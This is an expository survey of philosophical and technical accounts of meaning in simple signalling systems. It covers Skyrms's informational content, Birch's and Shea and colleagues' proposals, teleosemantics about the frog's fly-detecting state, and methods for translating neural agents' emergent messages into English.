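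Chen notes that neither model contains a separate mark of mood, like the difference in form between "The door is closed" and "Close the door". He adds one in a game where messages have two parts. The sender sees two features of the world and the receiver sees a third. The first feature determines whether the receiver's observation matters. If it doesn't, the best act depends only on the second feature, and if it does, the receiver has to combine the second feature with what it sees. Of the 24 codes that always lead to the best act, eight use one part of the message to track the first feature and the other part to track the second. About a third of the simulated learners that reached one of the 24 codes reached one of these eight.

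Chen interprets the part that tracks the first feature as a marker of mood. If this part has one value, the receiver can act on the message at once, as with an instruction, but if it has the other, the receiver has learned a fact and must look for itself before acting. He accepts that it is also legitimate to interpret this part as simply reporting the first feature, which would make every message a statement. The earlier disagreement about signal A can therefore arise again about the marker.

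### Bergman's case for accepting indeterminacy

*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Karl Bergman, 2021) argues that we should accept indeterminacy in simple representations as real. It discusses a frog that, like Planer and Godfrey-Smith's sensory system, can't tell flies from other small, dark, moving objects, and shoots out its tongue at all of them. Some state inside the frog links what it sees to what its tongue does, and philosophers disagree about whether this state means that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that a small dark thing is moving.

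They also disagree about which answer a good theory should give. People expect content to make sense of an animal's behaviour, and the frog's behaviour makes most sense if its state means that there is food. They also expect content to reflect what the animal can tell apart, and the frog can't tell a fly from an airgun pellet. Bergman finds no neutral way to decide which expectation matters more. Developing an argument by David Papineau, he concludes that the state has no single determinate content, because this best explains the disagreement. He suggests that it has several contents at once, and cites Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations as a precedent.

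Quine thought that none of the rival translations would be the correct one, whereas Bergman thinks all the rival contents are real and a complete description of the frog's state would have to mention all of them. But the range is limited, since nobody thinks the state means that there is a pellet. Bergman adds that a talking frog could still act on a sentence with this kind of indeterminate meaning. He doesn't expect human beliefs to have the same problem, because he thinks taking part in inference makes content determinate.

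Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since people can disagree for a long time about questions that have answers. Bergman's case is stronger because both sides can agree about what triggers the frog's tongue and what made the behaviour useful to its ancestors. They may then disagree only about which of the two to call "the content". A critic could still hope for a theory that gives a good reason to choose one.

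Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes two criteria for judging a theory that assigns several contents to one representation. The first, theoretical adequacy, requires the theory to let content do what we expect of it, which is to set a standard that a representation can fail to meet, make sense of behaviour, and carry information about the world. The second, extensional adequacy, requires the theory to account for the contents people ascribe before they have a theory.

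Bergman thinks a theory with several contents can meet the first criterion because each content sets its own standard of correctness. When the frog shoots its tongue at a pellet, its state is correct as a representation of a small dark thing and incorrect as a representation of a fly. A state can then be correct to some degree, or in some respects and not others. This is awkward for anyone who equates correctness with truth, since philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing. The contents must also be compatible, because a state that meant both that there was a fly and that there was no fly could not guide anyone.

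Such a theory can also explain why people ascribe different contents to the frog's state, since each of them may have identified only part of what it means. It does less well with contents that nobody would ascribe. The version Bergman tests allows the frog's state to mean that there is a certain image on its retina, and he leaves open whether to accept this or look for a stricter theory. He had earlier defended indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness, but he gave up the comparison in 2024 because a list of contents has a sharp boundary, unlike the meaning of a vague word.

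### Does "undivided" only name the problem?

A critic could say that "undivided" is just a label for our inability to decide whether A was a statement or an instruction.

The best reply is that A has a definite content, but one that is coarser than the content of an English sentence. Japanese has different words for an elder brother and a younger brother, so someone translating "my brother" into Japanese often has to choose between them. The English word still has a determinate meaning, even though it doesn't distinguish elder from younger. Similarly, A doesn't distinguish stating from instructing. No single English sentence has the same content as A, but we can still describe that content exactly in English by saying that the sender sends A when the lamp is red and that A leads the receiver to press left.

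This account also explains mistakes. If the sender sends A when the lamp is green, the sender has made the mistake. If the lamp is red and the sender sends A, but the receiver presses right, the receiver has made it. We can tell who is at fault without first deciding whether A is a statement or an instruction.

Millikan's contrast between the chicks and an animal that can reason suggests a way to test the account. Suppose we give a trained receiver a new task, picking either a red or a green tile. If it picks the red tile when it gets A, without any more training, it can use the information about colour separately from the act of pressing left. "The light is red" would then be a better translation of A than "press left". An urn learner could not pass this test, because its urn for A contains only balls marked left and right.

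The reply works less well for the frog. "The light is red" and "press left" can be two sides of one content because the first is about the state and the second is about the act. But "there is a fly" and "there is a small dark thing" are both about the state, and only the second is true of a pellet. We can't avoid the choice by saying that the content is "a fly or a small dark thing", because a fly is a small dark thing, so this is the same as choosing the second. The same difficulty arises with dogs and bright patches. Even if A's content is undivided, we still need an account of which state it tracks.

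## The view that information or function fixes the meaning

To find out which state signal A tracks, an observer could check how often the lamp is red when the sender sends A, or which conditions made it worthwhile in the past to act on A. Some philosophers think that facts of one kind or the other, statistical or historical, give a simple signal all its meaning. Neither kind requires the agents to have thoughts, so both exist for urn learners and neural networks.

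### Information as a change in probability

Skyrms set out the statistical account in his book *Signals* (2010). The account builds on information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication channels. Skyrms thought the tools of information theory could explain meaning, which information theorists usually set aside. On his account, a signal carries information about a state if the probability of the state given the signal differs from the state's overall probability.

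The informational content of a signal m is a list with one entry for each state:

log₂ ( p(state given m) / p(state) )

The fraction is greater than 1 if the state is more likely given the signal, and less than 1 if it is less likely. Taking the logarithm turns these into positive and negative numbers, and a state whose probability stays the same gets 0. The entries are measured in bits, so a state that becomes twice as likely gets an entry of one bit.

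Suppose the lamp has four equally likely colours, and the sender sends A whenever the lamp is red and never otherwise. Given A, the probability of red rises from 1/4 to 1, so its entry is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The probability of each other colour falls to 0. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches 0, so Skyrms gives these colours an entry of minus infinity.

Now suppose a noisy sender sends A 70 percent of the time when the colour is red and 10 percent of the time for each of the other colours. It would send A in a quarter of all rounds, and 70 percent of those rounds would be red.

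| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the signal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability given A, perfect sender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content of A, perfect sender | 2 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Probability given A, noisy sender | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Content of A, noisy sender | 1.485 | −1.322 | −1.322 | −1.322 |

Skyrms measures how much information a signal carries by averaging its entries, weighting each by the probability of its state given the signal. The perfect A carries 2 bits, because colours with probability 0 add nothing to the average. The noisy A carries 0.7 × 1.485 − 0.3 × 1.322, or about 0.64 bits.

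Skyrms treats ordinary propositions as a special case. When a signal rules out some states, we can express its content by listing the states that remain. The perfect A means "red", and a signal that ruled out only blue and yellow would mean "red or green". The noisy A carries information but rules nothing out, so it has no propositional content.

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is and has no use for the change in the probabilities. He suggests using the probabilities given the signal as the content. The noisy A would then have the content (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The two versions differ on a forecast of a 50 percent chance of rain in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecast changes no probabilities, so every entry on Skyrms's list is 0, but it still differs from other forecasts the weather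 service might have issued. Godfrey-Smith sees no need to pick one version as the content.

The same calculation works for acts. In the lamp game with two colours, A raises both the probability that the light is red and the probability that the receiver presses left from 1/2 to 1. It carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act, so the calculation doesn't favour "the light is red" over "press left". The calculation is equally compatible with the view that A has a primitive content that covers both. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reserve the term "propositional meaning" for the part about states, but this is only a choice of terminology.

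Both numbers can also be at their maximum when the players always fail, as Skyrms (2008) points out in a draft of *Signals*. If the sender sends A for red and the receiver presses the right-hand button whenever it gets A, A still carries one bit about the lamp and one about the button. Skyrms adds that a pair transmits information successfully only if the receiver acts as it would have if it had seen the state itself. That condition depends on the rewards, which his list of logarithms does not include.

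### Signals that are false

Suppose a sender sends A for every red lamp and also, about once in a thousand rounds, for a green one. On Skyrms's account, the occasional green lamp becomes part of what A means, though it is natural to think that A means "red" and that the sender sometimes makes a mistake.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that this always happens. For A to have a content that excludes green, the probability of green given A must be 0. Skyrms takes probabilities to be frequencies, so the sender must never send A when the lamp is green. But A would be false only if the sender sent it when the lamp was green, so no signal can ever be false.

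Fred Dretske, who based a theory of content on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), argued against fixing this by ignoring very small probabilities. If a signal carries the information that p and the information that q, it should also carry the information that p and q. But if 99 percent were enough, a signal could make each 99 percent likely and both together only 98 percent likely.

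Skyrms says a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that isn't actual or lowers the probability of the actual state. Godfrey-Smith thinks this definition is too broad. If a sender uses A for both red and green lamps, then sending A for a red lamp counts as misinformation because it raises the probability of green. But "red or green" is true, and the sender has only told the receiver less than it could have.

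Birch repairs the view by defining a signal's propositional content as what it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the agents' current behaviour. A separating equilibrium is a stable pattern of use in which the sender has a different signal for each state of the world. For the sender that occasionally slips, the nearest one links A with red and B with green. A therefore means "red", and the signals the sender sends by mistake are false.

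Birch illustrates this with the Philip Sidney game. The sender is either healthy or needy and can signal at some loss to itself. The donor, who is related to the sender, decides whether to give it water. In one equilibrium, needy senders always signal and some healthy ones do too. The signal rules out neither condition, so on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content. But a small change in the payoffs would usually create an equilibrium in which only needy senders signal. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

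It is less clear what to conclude about agents that are still learning. When the urn learners start, the two signalling systems are equally near, so A has no determinate content, which seems right. But after one lucky success with red, A and left, the system that links A with red is slightly nearer. On Birch's account, A would then mean "red", even though the pair could still end up using A for green.

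Skyrms and Barrett raise a different problem. Suppose there are three equally likely colours and three signals. The sender sends A for both red and green. For blue, it sends B one percent of the time and C the rest of the time. The receiver nearly always responds to A with the right act for red, and to B and C with the right act for blue. The smallest change that would give each colour its own signal is to move the rarely used B to green. Birch's account therefore implies that B means "green", even though the sender sends it only for blue.

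On their own proposal, a signal's content comes from situations in which the sender and receiver want the same thing. If behaviour in those situations is at or near an equilibrium, the content is the information the signal carries at that equilibrium. The villagers' word "wolf" would not get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf even if false alarms outnumbered real ones. The *Photinus* flash gets its meaning from females that are ready to mate, so a *Photuris* female that copies it is sending a false signal. In the example with three colours, B means "blue".

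Artificial agents that always share a reward have no conflict of interest to set aside. For them, the proposal allows for rare slips from an otherwise perfect code, but a regular mistake becomes part of the meaning. If a sender regularly uses A for both red and orange lamps, A means "red or orange". In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga asks why a shared interest should make such errors impossible, since two agents with the same goal can still get things wrong.

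Skyrms and Barrett do not think that one account has to be right in every detail, and they find it somewhat reassuring that the proposals often agree. But the proposals sometimes disagree, as they do about B, even though they start from the same facts about how the agents behave. Someone who thinks that B has a determinate meaning needs a reason to prefer one proposal, and that reason can't depend on already knowing what B means.

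### What made acting on the signal worthwhile

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep informational content but add a second kind, functional content. A signal's functional content is the condition whose presence explains why the agents' use of the signal has become stable. For example, vervet monkeys run for the trees when they hear a certain call. If running has helped them because there was sometimes a snake nearby, the call means that there is a snake, even if most of the calls are false alarms.

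A signal has functional content only if a selection process keeps the agents at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least one other signal. To calculate the content, Shea and colleagues find a baseline, which is the average reward the agents would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always did the single act that was best overall. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, they then calculate how far the reward exceeds the baseline. A state counts only if both agents do better than the baseline. They multiply each excess by the probability of the state given the signal, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

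In the lamp game with two colours, the baseline is 1/2, and both agents earn 1 when the sender sends A for a red lamp. The sender uses A in no other state, so its functional content is "red". If a pair always fails, A has no functional content, because the agents never do better than the baseline. The urn learners' signals also have no functional content after the first lucky round, because the learners haven't yet reached an equilibrium.

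Shea and colleagues also count learning as a process of selection, so a trained agent's history of rewards can take the place of its ancestors' survival. Every "left" ball that the urn receiver has added to its urn for A came from a round in which the lamp was red, and these rounds explain why it now presses left when it receives A. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a record of a neural network's training. Once they stop the training, no process of selection maintains the code, so they would have to rely on the rewards that shaped it.

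This also gives a clear answer for the two agents that take turns and use opposite codes. Both agents have earned their rewards by linking A with red when the first agent sends and with green when the second sends. A therefore has one functional content in each direction, and the observer doesn't need to find a single meaning that the agents share.

Shea and colleagues give an example in which the informational and functional contents differ. In terms of the lamp game, there are three equally likely colours and three buttons but only two signals. Both agents earn the rewards in this table:

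| Lamp | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| green | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If the receiver ignored the signals, it would do best by always pressing right, for an average of 4. With two signals, the agents do best when the sender uses A for red and green and B for blue, and the receiver presses left for A and right for B. They then earn 7, 4 and 10, for an average of 7.

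Given A, the lamp is equally likely to be red or green, so the signal's informational content is "red or green". Its functional content includes only the states in which the agents earn more than the baseline of 4. They earn 7 when the lamp is red and 4 when it is green, so the functional content is just "red". If the sender sends A when the lamp is green, the signal is true according to its informational content but false according to its functional content.

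Shea and colleagues accept both informational and functional content, because they think the two explain different things. Functional content helps explain deception. In one of their examples, some low-quality males imitate the display of high-quality males. Females benefit from responding only when the male is of high quality, so the display's functional content is that he is, and the imitators' displays are false. The display's informational content can't explain the deception, because it includes both kinds of male.

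However, the result in the three-colour example depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the sender switched to B for green lamps, the receiver would press right and both agents would earn 0 instead of 4. The green lamps therefore help to explain why the sender keeps to its rule, although they don't count towards the functional content. The result is also sensitive to small changes in reward. If pressing left for a green lamp earned 4.1 instead of 4, the content would be about 97 percent red and 3 percent green, and we would summarise it as "red or green" instead of "red". Shea and colleagues say that functional content can be defined in other ways. For games in which sending a signal reduces the reward, they consider comparing the agents' rewards with those in nearby situations instead of with a single baseline. If we did the same here, green would probably count.

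### What the frog's state means

Functional content is a precise version of teleosemantics, the theory that bases content on function. The theory's best-known problem, which Bergman discusses, is whether a frog's state represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

The history of selection rules out some meanings. Swallowing an airgun pellet never helped a frog to survive, so the state doesn't mean that there is a pellet. But when a fly fed one of the frog's ancestors, the fly was also food and a small dark moving thing, so the occasions when snapping helped are the same under all three descriptions.

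In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. Horizontal indeterminacy is about which stage of the causal chain the state represents, which might be the fly itself or the pattern of light that it casts on the frog's eye. Even if we know that the state represents the thing in front of the frog, there is still vertical indeterminacy, because the state might represent that thing as a fly, as food or as something small.

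Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that the state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. Vision scientists explain how the frog catches its prey by identifying the features that activate cells in its visual system, and these cells respond to size, shade and movement, not to nutritional value. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything.

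Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the representation. The frog's tongue has the function of getting food into its stomach. For Millikan, the representation means whatever condition the simplest explanation of the tongue's past success has to mention, which is roughly that there was food for the frog. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake. Her test also rules out the pattern of light on the eye as the meaning, because the pattern itself doesn't feed the frog. But Artiga argues that the test doesn't solve the vertical problem. The frog's prey also had to be small enough to swallow and free of poison, and these facts explain its success as well.

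Artiga therefore adds another step. He takes the properties that Millikan's test doesn't rule out and chooses the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a fly explains why something is small, has wings and is nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So the state represents a fly, and a toad snaps at a piece of cardboard because it wrongly represents a fly. He adapts the idea from Manolo Martínez, who identified the content with a natural kind whose properties some mechanism keeps together. Artiga appeals to explanation instead because a property such as redness might not be such a kind.

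Artiga's rule gives a less specific meaning when an animal eats several kinds of prey. Dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers, and none of these explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the dragonfly's state then represents a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper, or any of its other prey. The same would be true of a real frog, which also eats things other than flies.

Neander, Millikan and Artiga could agree on all the facts about the frog and still give three different answers, which is why critics such as Bergman think the facts do not determine which answer is right. Artiga defends his rule by pointing out that "fly" helps us explain the frog's behaviour. But Neander can explain at least as easily why the frog snaps at pellets, since they are small and dark and can move. Artiga also argues that his rule fits the contents that scientists and ordinary people ascribe,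 but he admits that they disagree about which content is right.

He has a more general reason for wanting a single answer. He thinks that if we accept indeterminacy for the frog, we will probably have to accept it for many human brain states too, which would fit badly with cognitive science. This is a real problem, but how serious it is depends on whether cognitive scientists need their explanations to use a single content or could manage with a small range of them.

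The three rules also give different answers about the sender whose training photographs of dogs all had a bright patch at upper left. By Neander's rule, A means whatever the sender's network has learned to respond to, which researchers could investigate by showing it a photograph of a dog at night. By Artiga's rule, A may mean "a dog with a bright patch", because neither feature explains the other. Millikan's rule is harder to apply because a dog in a photograph does nothing for the receiver, whereas a fly feeds a frog. The receiver is rewarded for picking the sender's photograph, whatever it shows, and agents have learned to succeed at such tasks even with images of random noise.

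None of these rules helps much in choosing between "a rabbit" and "an undetached part of a rabbit". These readings are coextensive, so they have the same history of reward and the same probability given the signal. To apply Artiga's rule, we would have to decide whether the rabbit explains its parts or the parts explain the rabbit. That is a metaphysical question, and the agents' training provides no evidence about it.

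### Which states are there?

All of these calculations start from a list of states that somebody has to write. In the example with two colours, suppose that half of the red lamps are crimson and half are scarlet. An observer who lists the states as red and green will find a separating equilibrium in which A means "red". If the observer instead lists crimson, scarlet and green, there are three states and only two signals, so there can be no separating equilibrium. If we added a third signal to create one, A might end up meaning either "crimson" or "scarlet". Birch's account no longer gives a determinate answer, even though the agents haven't changed.

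Birch calls this the partition problem and admits he has no solution. He describes vervet monkeys that sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, some of these calls are mistakes. If both are one state, "large cat", the calls may all be correct. Skyrms also knew of the problem and left the choice of game to the modeller.

In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga objects that what a signal means should not depend on the theorist's interests or modelling choices. His first reason is that people use content to explain behaviour, and what makes a monkey run for cover can't depend on which model a philosopher prefers. His second is that the modeller's interests and decisions themselves have content, so a theory that relied on them to explain meaning would be circular.

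This leads to a dilemma for anyone who thinks meaning is just a kind of information. If the modeller is free to choose the states, the signal's meaning depends on the modeller. If some principle determines the right states, it must explain why a monkey's calls are about eagles, leopards and snakes, and not about feathers, spotted fur and fake skin. Artiga thinks any principle that could do this would already be a theory of meaning, so the information calculation would rely on an answer to the question it was supposed to settle.

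Artiga allows that the models can still be useful. He compares them to the MONIAC, a machine that modelled the British economy by pumping water between tanks. The flow of water could help economists understand the flow of money, even though money is not water. Similarly, the amount of information in a signal might be a good guide to what it means without being its meaning.

The dilemma is less of a problem for someone who accepts functional content. Artiga says that functional content might share some of the same difficulties, but that his main arguments are not aimed at it. Its defenders already hold that a state is relevant if it makes a difference to the reward. Birch mentions a principle of this kind, on which two supposed states count as one if they lead to the same payoffs in all circumstances. He worries that payoffs in nature depend on such fine details of the environment that hardly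 any two situations would count as the same state.

Simple artificial agents avoid this worry, because a programmer has written down exactly what earns a reward. Pressing left earns 1 whether the lamp is crimson or scarlet, so crimson and scarlet are the same state, and any observer can check this in the program. The principle works less well for the discrimination task, where the right choice is different for each photograph, so each photograph is a separate state. If the sender uses A for a thousand photographs of dogs, A would mean that the sender has seen one of those thousand photographs, and "a dog" would only be the observer's summary of that list.

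## The view that a translation is right when it gives listeners the same beliefs

Researchers who train agents usually want to know what the agents are signalling without first settling what content is or which states to list. One way to find out is to translate the code into English and judge each translation by its effect on a listener. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gave this approach its basic rule that two messages mean the same if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's state. "Neuralese" is the paper's name for the messages that neural networks learn to send each other. In its experiments, each message was a list of 64 numbers.

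Translation programs for human languages usually learn from parallel texts, such as the same speech in French and English. Neuralese has no parallel texts, and nobody speaks both it and English. Researchers could collect what an agent and a person say in the same state, but the two messages might serve different purposes. At a crossing, a person might report where the car is while an agent says it is about to leave. Andreas and colleagues therefore compare messages through the game, which people and agents can both play.

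### Two ways to translate "hexagon"

We could compare what listeners come to believe or what they do. Andreas and colleagues use a small example to show that the two comparisons can give different results. The version below fills in the shapes.

In one game, a speaker sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, each equally often. The listener can't see the shape and must pull a lever marked "large" or one marked "small" to match its size. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Players who share the first language always succeed, but those who share the second succeed at best two times out of three, because "many" covers both the large hexagon and the small octagon.

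| Message | Probability of triangle, hexagon, octagon | Best lever |
|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0, 1, 0 | large |
| "few" | 1, 0, 0 | large |
| "many" | 0, ½, ½ | either |

If we match beliefs, "hexagon" translates as "many", because a listener who hears "many" thinks there is an even chance that the shape is the hexagon, while one who hears "few" is certain that it isn't. But "hexagon" translates as "few" if we match behaviour, because only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, even though the listener does so because of a false belief.

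The two translators agree about how speakers of both languages use every word, so the translation depends on which criterion they choose. Andreas and colleagues chose beliefs because they wanted to help people understand what an agent is doing, and someone who heard "few" would be misled. They accept that an engineer who only wanted people and agents to work well together would naturally choose behaviour.

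Matching behaviour also can't distinguish two states that call for the same act. Both "triangle" and "hexagon" make the listener pull "large", so the two words are synonyms by this criterion, even within the language that has a name for each shape.

### How the score works

To turn the rule into a procedure, Andreas and colleagues define the belief that a message z gives a listener who is looking at y. For each state x that the speaker might be in, the belief is

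p(x given z, y) = p(z given x) × p(x, y) / Σ p(z given x′) × p(x′, y)

The formula applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's habits. The numerator is how often a speaker in state x sends z, multiplied by how often x occurs together with y. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible state x′, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The score for translating z as z′ measures how far apart the two beliefs are:

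q(z, z′) = average over contexts of Σ p(x given z, y) × log [ p(x given z, y) / p(x given z′, y) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The score is the average divergence over the contexts in which the messages are likely to come up, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

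In the example with three shapes, the listener sees nothing, so there is only one context. Translating "hexagon" as "many" scores log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms). Translating it as "few" scores infinity, because "few" rules out the hexagon. In the other direction, "many" has no good translation. Each shape's name rules out at least one shape that "many" leaves open, so all three names score infinity.

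Andreas and colleagues also prove that matching beliefs limits how much reward a pair loses by communicating through the translator. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the listener always picks the act with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs. If the score is at most D, the pair's expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than that of a pair with a common language.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that swapping one belief for the other changes the expected reward of any act by at most √(D/2). The listener chooses using the translated belief, so it may underestimate the expected reward of the best act by up to √(D/2) and overestimate that of the act it picks by up to the same amount. The expected reward of the chosen act is therefore at most √(2D) below that of the best act.

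The guarantee is useful only when the translation is already very good. For "hexagon" and "many", the limit on the loss is about 1.18, which is more than the maximum reward. For the guarantee to keep the loss below a tenth of the maximum reward, the score would have to be 0.005 or less.

### A test with human drivers

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on a colour-naming game, a game with photographs of birds, and a driving game. In the driving game, two cars that can't see each other must each reach a goal without colliding. The researchers recorded pairs of online workers exchanging more than 2,000 messages over close to 400 games.

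The main rival was direct translation, which chooses the phrase that people most often use in the states where an agent sends the message. If drivers said "ok" in most states, direct translation would translate most messages as "ok", even if a listener could learn little from it. Belief matching looks for a phrase, even a rarely used one, that picks out the same states as the message.

To test whether listeners formed true beliefs, the researchers gave a listener a translated message and two states, and asked which state the speaker had been in. Random guessing would be right half the time.

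| Speaker and listener | Random translation | Direct translation | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker, agent listener | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Agent speaker, simulated human listener | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Belief matching did best in both directions, but two agents using their own code scored 0.85, so the translator lost most of what an agent could learn from a message. Perhaps the people and the agents had different strategies, and no human phrase closely matched the agents' messages. The simulated human also agreed with real people's judgments only 77 percent of the time.

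The researchers then replayed recorded human games and gave an agent translations of the human driver's messages. With belief matching, the players completed 67 percent of the games, the same as with direct translation. They completed 64 percent even when the translations were random. Most of the driving evidently didn't depend on understanding the messages, so this result is weak evidence of whether a translation was right.

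The method worked better in the colour game. The simulated human listener did slightly better with an agent's translated descriptions of colours than with descriptions by people. The agents seem to have found a more effective way to describe colours, and the translation preserved it.

### Ties for the best translation

Several phrases can share the best score, so scoring every phrase does not always identify one right translation. "A rabbit" and "an undetached part of a rabbit" apply to the same photographs, so they give a listener the same belief about which photograph the speaker saw. In the lamp game, "the light is red" and "press left" would also tie if people said them in exactly the same states.

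In practice, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" would never tie. Andreas and colleagues take their candidate phrases from what people said in recorded games or wrote in descriptions, and people don't talk about undetached rabbit parts, so that translation would never be scored. For Quine, excluding it because English speakers don't use it would not make "rabbit" the correct translation.

The score also depends on which states the game contains and how often each occurs, even when nobody changes which shapes they call "many". If we remove the octagon, "many" applies only to the hexagon and becomes a perfect translation of "hexagon", with a score of 0. If we keep the octagon but it appears only once for every 99 hexagons, the score is about 0.01.

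Andreas and colleagues assume that the game's designers have already supplied the states and their probabilities. In the game with photographs of dogs, the designers could distinguish "a dog" from "a bright patch" by adding a photograph of a dog at night, but no photograph would distinguish the rabbit from its parts.

The "beliefs" in the score are what an ideal listener would conclude from the speaker's habits, not states that researchers have found inside the agents. Andreas and colleagues say that neither people nor agents generally calculate these beliefs explicitly. They are the same probabilities that Godfrey-Smith proposed as a signal's content. Belief matching therefore shares the informational account's problem that a sender's regular mistakes become part of what its signals mean.

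### Translating with English captions

Belief matching needs people to play the same game as the agents, or at least to describe the same things. Unsupervised translation does without this by comparing patterns within each language. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, illustrate the idea with a little Welsh:

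| Welsh sentences | English sentences |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat sharks |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

Suppose we don't know which Welsh sentence translates which English one. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so they probably match too. "Eog" must then mean "salmon" and "bennog" must mean "herring".

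This reasoning fails without the first Welsh sentence, because we would know only that a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. The three could be sharks, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea (small crustaceans).

More sentences would help the translator, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some ambiguities can remain even with unlimited data, when different parts of a language have the same pattern. In their model, only part of the limit on the translator's errors shrinks as the data grow. The rest is smaller when each word has more relations with other words and when the two languages agree more about what is true. They conclude that complex languages should be easier to translate this way than simple ones, and their simulations of the model showed the same pattern.

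The theory assumes that there is a right translation. Goldwasser and colleagues, who hope to translate the calls of sperm whales, imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' language, and count any difference from her translation as an error. Quine would question whether two such mermaids must agree, since he thought two bilinguals could use both languages in the same way and still translate differently.

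In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) applied the method to artificial agents. They trained pairs of agents, which never saw any English, on discrimination tasks with about 117,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The sender sent a message of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to pick the sender's photograph out of ten.

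The translator was a language model that had already learned English. The researchers trained it further on the agents' messages and on human captions for photographs from the same collection, without pairing the messages with the captions. In part of this training, called back-translation, the model translated a text into the other language and back, and learned to recover the original. It also learned to repair texts that the researchers had scrambled.

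Levy and colleagues compared each translation with five human captions of the photograph and kept the best match. They used several measures, including BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and a CLIP score, for which a separate network judges how well a text fits the image. The games differed in the nine wrong candidates:

| Wrong candidates | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
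|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the target | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations were a little over a quarter of the way from the untrained agents' score to the captions' score. As a check, the researchers used the same system to translate Chinese captions into English, which gave a BLEU score of 5.65. All four emergent codes scored higher than that. But the system had far fewer Chinese captions than messages to learn from, so the higher scores are not good evidence that the agents' codes are closer to English than Chinese is.

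### How much the captions add

Translations of the untrained agents' messages, which served as a control, had almost no overlap with the captions. The translator therefore could not have produced its results for the trained agents from captions alone, so those agents' messages must carry information about the photographs.

But the translations contain much more detail than the messages seem to carry. One translation read "A man on a court with a tennis racket" when the photograph showed a woman. Another described a table with a laptop and a mouse, but the photograph had no mouse. Levy and colleagues selected these examples from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical ones are probably worse. In a separate test with simpler photographs, only 23 percent of messages went with a single broad group more than nine times out of ten. A vague message can still produce a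 precise sentence, because the translator can add details that are common in captions.

The captions also determine what the translations can be about. Caption writers name objects, so the translator does too. In the game with candidates from the same category, Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents signalled features such as camera angle, background or object size, but the translations still read like ordinary captions, such as "A man riding a skateboard down a street". If a sender responded only to the bright patch in photographs of dogs, the translator would probably still write "a dog", because captions often mention dogs and rarely mention bright patches.

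Back-translation can't detect this kind of error. Suppose the translator always wrote "cat" for the agents' dog message and "dog" for their cat message, and made the same swap on the way back. Every message would come back unchanged, just as every message about the three lamps kept its truth value when we rotated the referents. Levy and colleagues suggest that future researchers give the back-translated messages to the receiver and check whether it can still use them. This test would detect lost information but not the swap.

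The patterns in the captions can rule out the swap. If dogs appear with frisbees more often than cats do, the translator can look for the same difference in the messages. This is evidence about which scenes a message goes with, because the agents saw the same kinds of scenes as the people who wrote the captions. But when several English phrases fit those scenes equally well, the translator chooses the one that people would write.

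Researchers could find out how much of the score comes from the captions by shuffling the trained agents' messages among the photographs before scoring the translations. The translator would then write equally fluent captions for the wrong photographs. Untrained agents are a weaker control because their messages didn't lead to fluent captions.

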